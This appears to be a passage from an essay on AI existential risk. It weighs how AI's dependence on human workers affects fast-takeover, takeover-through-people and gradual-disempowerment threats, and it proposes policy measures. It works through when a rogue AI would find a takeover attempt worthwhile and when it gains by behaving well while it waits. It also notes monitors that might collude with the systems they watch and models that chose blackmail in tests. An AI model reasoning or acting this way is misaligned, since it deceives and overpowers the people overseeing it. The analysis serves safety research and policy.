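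Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four "survival stories". In a *technical plateau*, scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a *cultural plateau*, people ban the research that would make AI that powerful. In *alignment*, powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, and in *oversight*, people can reliably detect and disable systems that lack such goals. Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing once those before it have failed, the risk is about 6%. A fifth story equally likely to fail would cut this to about 3%.

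Dependence on people would make a weak fifth story. Svarc notes in *Defending Alignment* that the argument covers the next few thousand years, so the dependence would have to last that long. Even Lee, who expects it to last for decades, gives only a 10–20% chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient. If that chance is 15%, the fifth story would reduce the risk from 6.3% to 5.3%. This estimate is probably generous, since the story matters only if AI has already become extremely powerful.

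Dependence might do more good by giving people time to make the other stories come true. If the delay reduced the chance of failure from 50% to 40% for both alignment and oversight, the risk would fall to 4%. These figures are invented, but they show how a temporary limit could reduce the risk more than a small chance of a permanent one, if people use the time.

People could also survive but lose control, since an AI that needed workers might keep humanity alive for centuries and rule it throughout. Svarc observes that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne seem to treat existential risk and the destruction of humanity as interchangeable. An AI that depends on people could cause an existential catastrophe without destroying humanity.

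Dung objects in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the four stories may leave out some ways humanity could survive, in which case the method would overestimate the risk. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems that keep growing more powerful. AI's dependence on people supports his objection, though only slightly if it is temporary. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. The same doubt applies to dependence, because a threat to stop working is a form of deterrence.

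### When a takeover attempt is worth the risk

An AI that could take over might still have no reason to try. The second essay in Carlsmith's series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* examines when it would. The AI must act on plans, consider going rogue as one of them, and stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. It must also care about results in the world over a long enough period to gain power and use it. An AI that wants only to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes may not have time to steal more computers. Carlsmith expects companies to create systems that roughly meet these conditions just by trying to build good AI employees.

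He is less sure about the last condition, that going rogue must look better to the AI than its best alternative. This depends on its chance of success and on four features of its motives. *Ambition* is how much it values the power it would gain, and *inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it. *Failure aversion* is how much it dislikes trying and failing, and *satisfaction* is how good it finds the option of behaving itself. Writing these as $A$, $I$, $F$ and $S$, and the chance of success as $p$, a simple version of the comparison is

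$$p(A-I)-(1-p)F > S, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{S+F}{A-I+F}.$$

With $A = 100$, $I = 10$, $F = 50$ and $S = 20$, the AI should try only if its chance of success is above 50%. If people made good behaviour more rewarding and raised $S$ to 48, the threshold would rise to 70%.

Dependence on people lowers $p$ and can also make an AI's inhibitions more effective. An AI with hundreds of easy ways to take over could probably find one that avoided whatever it disliked doing, but if its only route is to lie to a technician, even a crude aversion to lying might stop it. However, if an AI has no aversion to failure and gets nothing from behaving well, perhaps because it expects its developer to delete it, then $F$ and $S$ are both zero. Any chance of success is then enough for it to try, so needing human help would not deter it.

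Thorstad doubts that many AI systems would want that much power. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand such instructions better than people assumed in older stories about AI. It is weaker evidence about what they would do, since models chose blackmail in Anthropic's tests even though they could surely have explained why it is wrong.

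Carlsmith thinks people may well avoid a world in which a single AI can easily take over, because other AI systems would help to guard against it. But people would then depend on those systems. An AI that monitors another could approve behaviour it recognizes as dangerous, or two companies' models could go rogue separately while people were relying on one to stop the other. A disaster is less likely if it requires several AI systems to misbehave, particularly if people have time to deal with the first before the next one does. Still, Carlsmith expects that, without a great deal of successful work to restrict what AI systems can do, humanity will come to depend on their choosing not to seize power.

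### Slow institutions as protection

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for calm even though they call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They think how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI improves. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are.

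The same delays would slow a misaligned AI that gains power through legitimate use. If a hospital takes three years to approve a system, other hospitals may find its faults first. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers, where it has progressed rapidly, and its performance on open-ended work. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. A takeover would be extremely open-ended, and an AI could not practise the whole of it thousands of times and get a score after each attempt.

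However, institutional delays restrain only those who wait for permission, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal did not wait. Kapoor and colleagues also want to remove delays that hold back useful technology, such as unnecessary obstacles to drug testing, so they are not counting on institutions to stay as slow as they are. They put more weight on *resilience*, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience helps against accidents, cyberattacks and failed takeover attempts, which leave people free to rebuild, but it does little good after a successful takeover, when people may not be allowed to rebuild.

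### Limits that may lapse

Many of the limits on a rogue AI come from measurements of systems that companies are trying hard to improve. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts. Most forecasters had expected too little:

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Most forecasters: by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three hours | It did so in April 2026 |
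| Todd: AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026 | It scored 94% by September 2026 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2024: AI would solve a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics around 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026 |
| Superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction: OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 | They reached $100 billion by July 2026 |

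Todd's review also partly supports Kapoor and colleagues. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had a large effect on economic output or employment. But AI companies' revenue grew faster than superforecasters predicted, and people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% most forecasters had expected. Adoption has been slower than progress in the laboratory but faster than expected. None of these forecasts concerned robot hands or chip factories. The review gives good reason not to rely on limits such as the forgetfulness of AI managers, but much less reason to expect physical labour to become unnecessary soon.

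A patient AI could wait for the limits to weaken. It might have a 10% chance of success now and expect a 60% chance in five years, when it will need far fewer people. Even with a 50% chance of being replaced in the meantime, its overall chance if it waits is 30%, so waiting is worthwhile. If waiting would raise its chance only to 15%, its overall chance would be 7.5% and it would do better to act now. The faster AI's need for people falls, the more an AI gains by behaving well for a few years, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence of its intentions.

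Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it is a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligence, because it could copy itself across the internet, hack critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it running. They compare people who hope to control it with small children trying to control an adult. The comparison is partly circular, because an adult is stronger than the children and can find his own food, while an AI still needs people to keep its power on.

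Rendall and colleagues' warning about complacency is harder to answer. They point out that decades without nuclear war have led governments to act as if deterrence will work for ever. Dependence on people could have the same effect, because each year that AI systems need human workers and cause no disaster would make it easier to argue for replacing a few more of those workers.

More experiments on current systems may not lead the two sides to agree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast. Optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects people's own AI assistants to block hostile persuasion much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy,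 a computer scientist, compares permanent control of a superintelligence to keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a century or more. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, but the finding fits the argument between Cotra and Lee, who agree that AI now needs tens of millions of workers but disagree about how long that will last.

A rogue AI's dependence on people therefore justifies less alarm about a fast takeover in the next few years, but not about the next few decades. It should also make people worry more about the other two threat models, because an AI that cannot act alone has reason to work through people or to wait.

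### What to do about each threat

Someone who mainly fears a fast takeover will want most of the safety work done before anyone builds a system capable of one. Developers would have to show that a model is aligned, restrict what it can reach and protect it from theft, and governments might have to limit how capable models become. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve safety alone and with other countries, and to avoid provoking a race with China, which they think is not yet determined to reach superintelligence first. A race would also reduce AI's dependence on people, since each side would have a reason to replace slow human workers and decision-makers before the other did.

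If an AI could take over through people, the people it might use need protection. Platforms can look for patterns in payments and job listings, employers can make it safe to report blackmail, and leaders can get second opinions from advisers their AI did not choose. Under Lee's physicalism, people should also stay in charge of power stations, weapons and laboratories. Requiring their signature is not enough, because tired overseers approve almost anything, so staff also need manual controls that software can't override and the skill to use them. Manufacturers could also send robots software updates in small batches, so that one hostile update could not take control of millions at once.

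The most useful step against gradual disempowerment is to keep institutions able to work without any particular AI. A hospital could run a ward without its AI for one day each month, and a bank could keep a second supplier's system ready. Governments would also have to decide how people keep their income and political influence once the economy needs less of their labour. A rule requiring companies to keep extra staff would have to cover all competitors.

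These priorities can conflict. Someone who fears a fast takeover may want to keep the most capable models out of most people's hands, while Kapoor and colleagues expect such models to remain widely available and want defences that work even so. They criticize both those who rely mainly on slowing AI's progress and those who try to preserve every existing job and procedure. But at least four measures make sense under all three threat models:

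| Measure | Against a fast takeover | Against takeover through people | Against slow loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the workers AI needs, as Cotra proposes | Shows when an AI could survive without people | Shows how many helpers it would need, and where | Shows how much bargaining power workers still have |
| Keep people in charge of physical infrastructure | Denies the AI the means to act alone | Forces it to win over more people | Preserves workers' ability to refuse |
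| Practise running essential services without AI | Lets people shut down a suspect system quickly | Weakens threats to disrupt those services | Keeps skills alive |
| Require prompt reports of AI misbehaviour | May reveal hidden aims before an attack | Helps investigators connect small incidents | Shows which institutions no longer notice misuse |

Practice is probably the easiest of these to start, because an institution can do it without waiting for a law or a treaty. It helps most with small failures and least against an AI that attacks everywhere at once. Prompt reporting would also have given Australia earlier warning of the Medicare breach.

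Counting the workers that AI systems need has to begin while the number is still large, so that governments can agree in advance what to do as it falls. For example, they could require stronger proof of alignment before AI systems need fewer than a million workers, and still stronger proof before the systems need fewer than 10,000. Without such a commitment, governments would have to decide at each stage whether to hold back an industry that was growing richer and had not yet caused a disaster.
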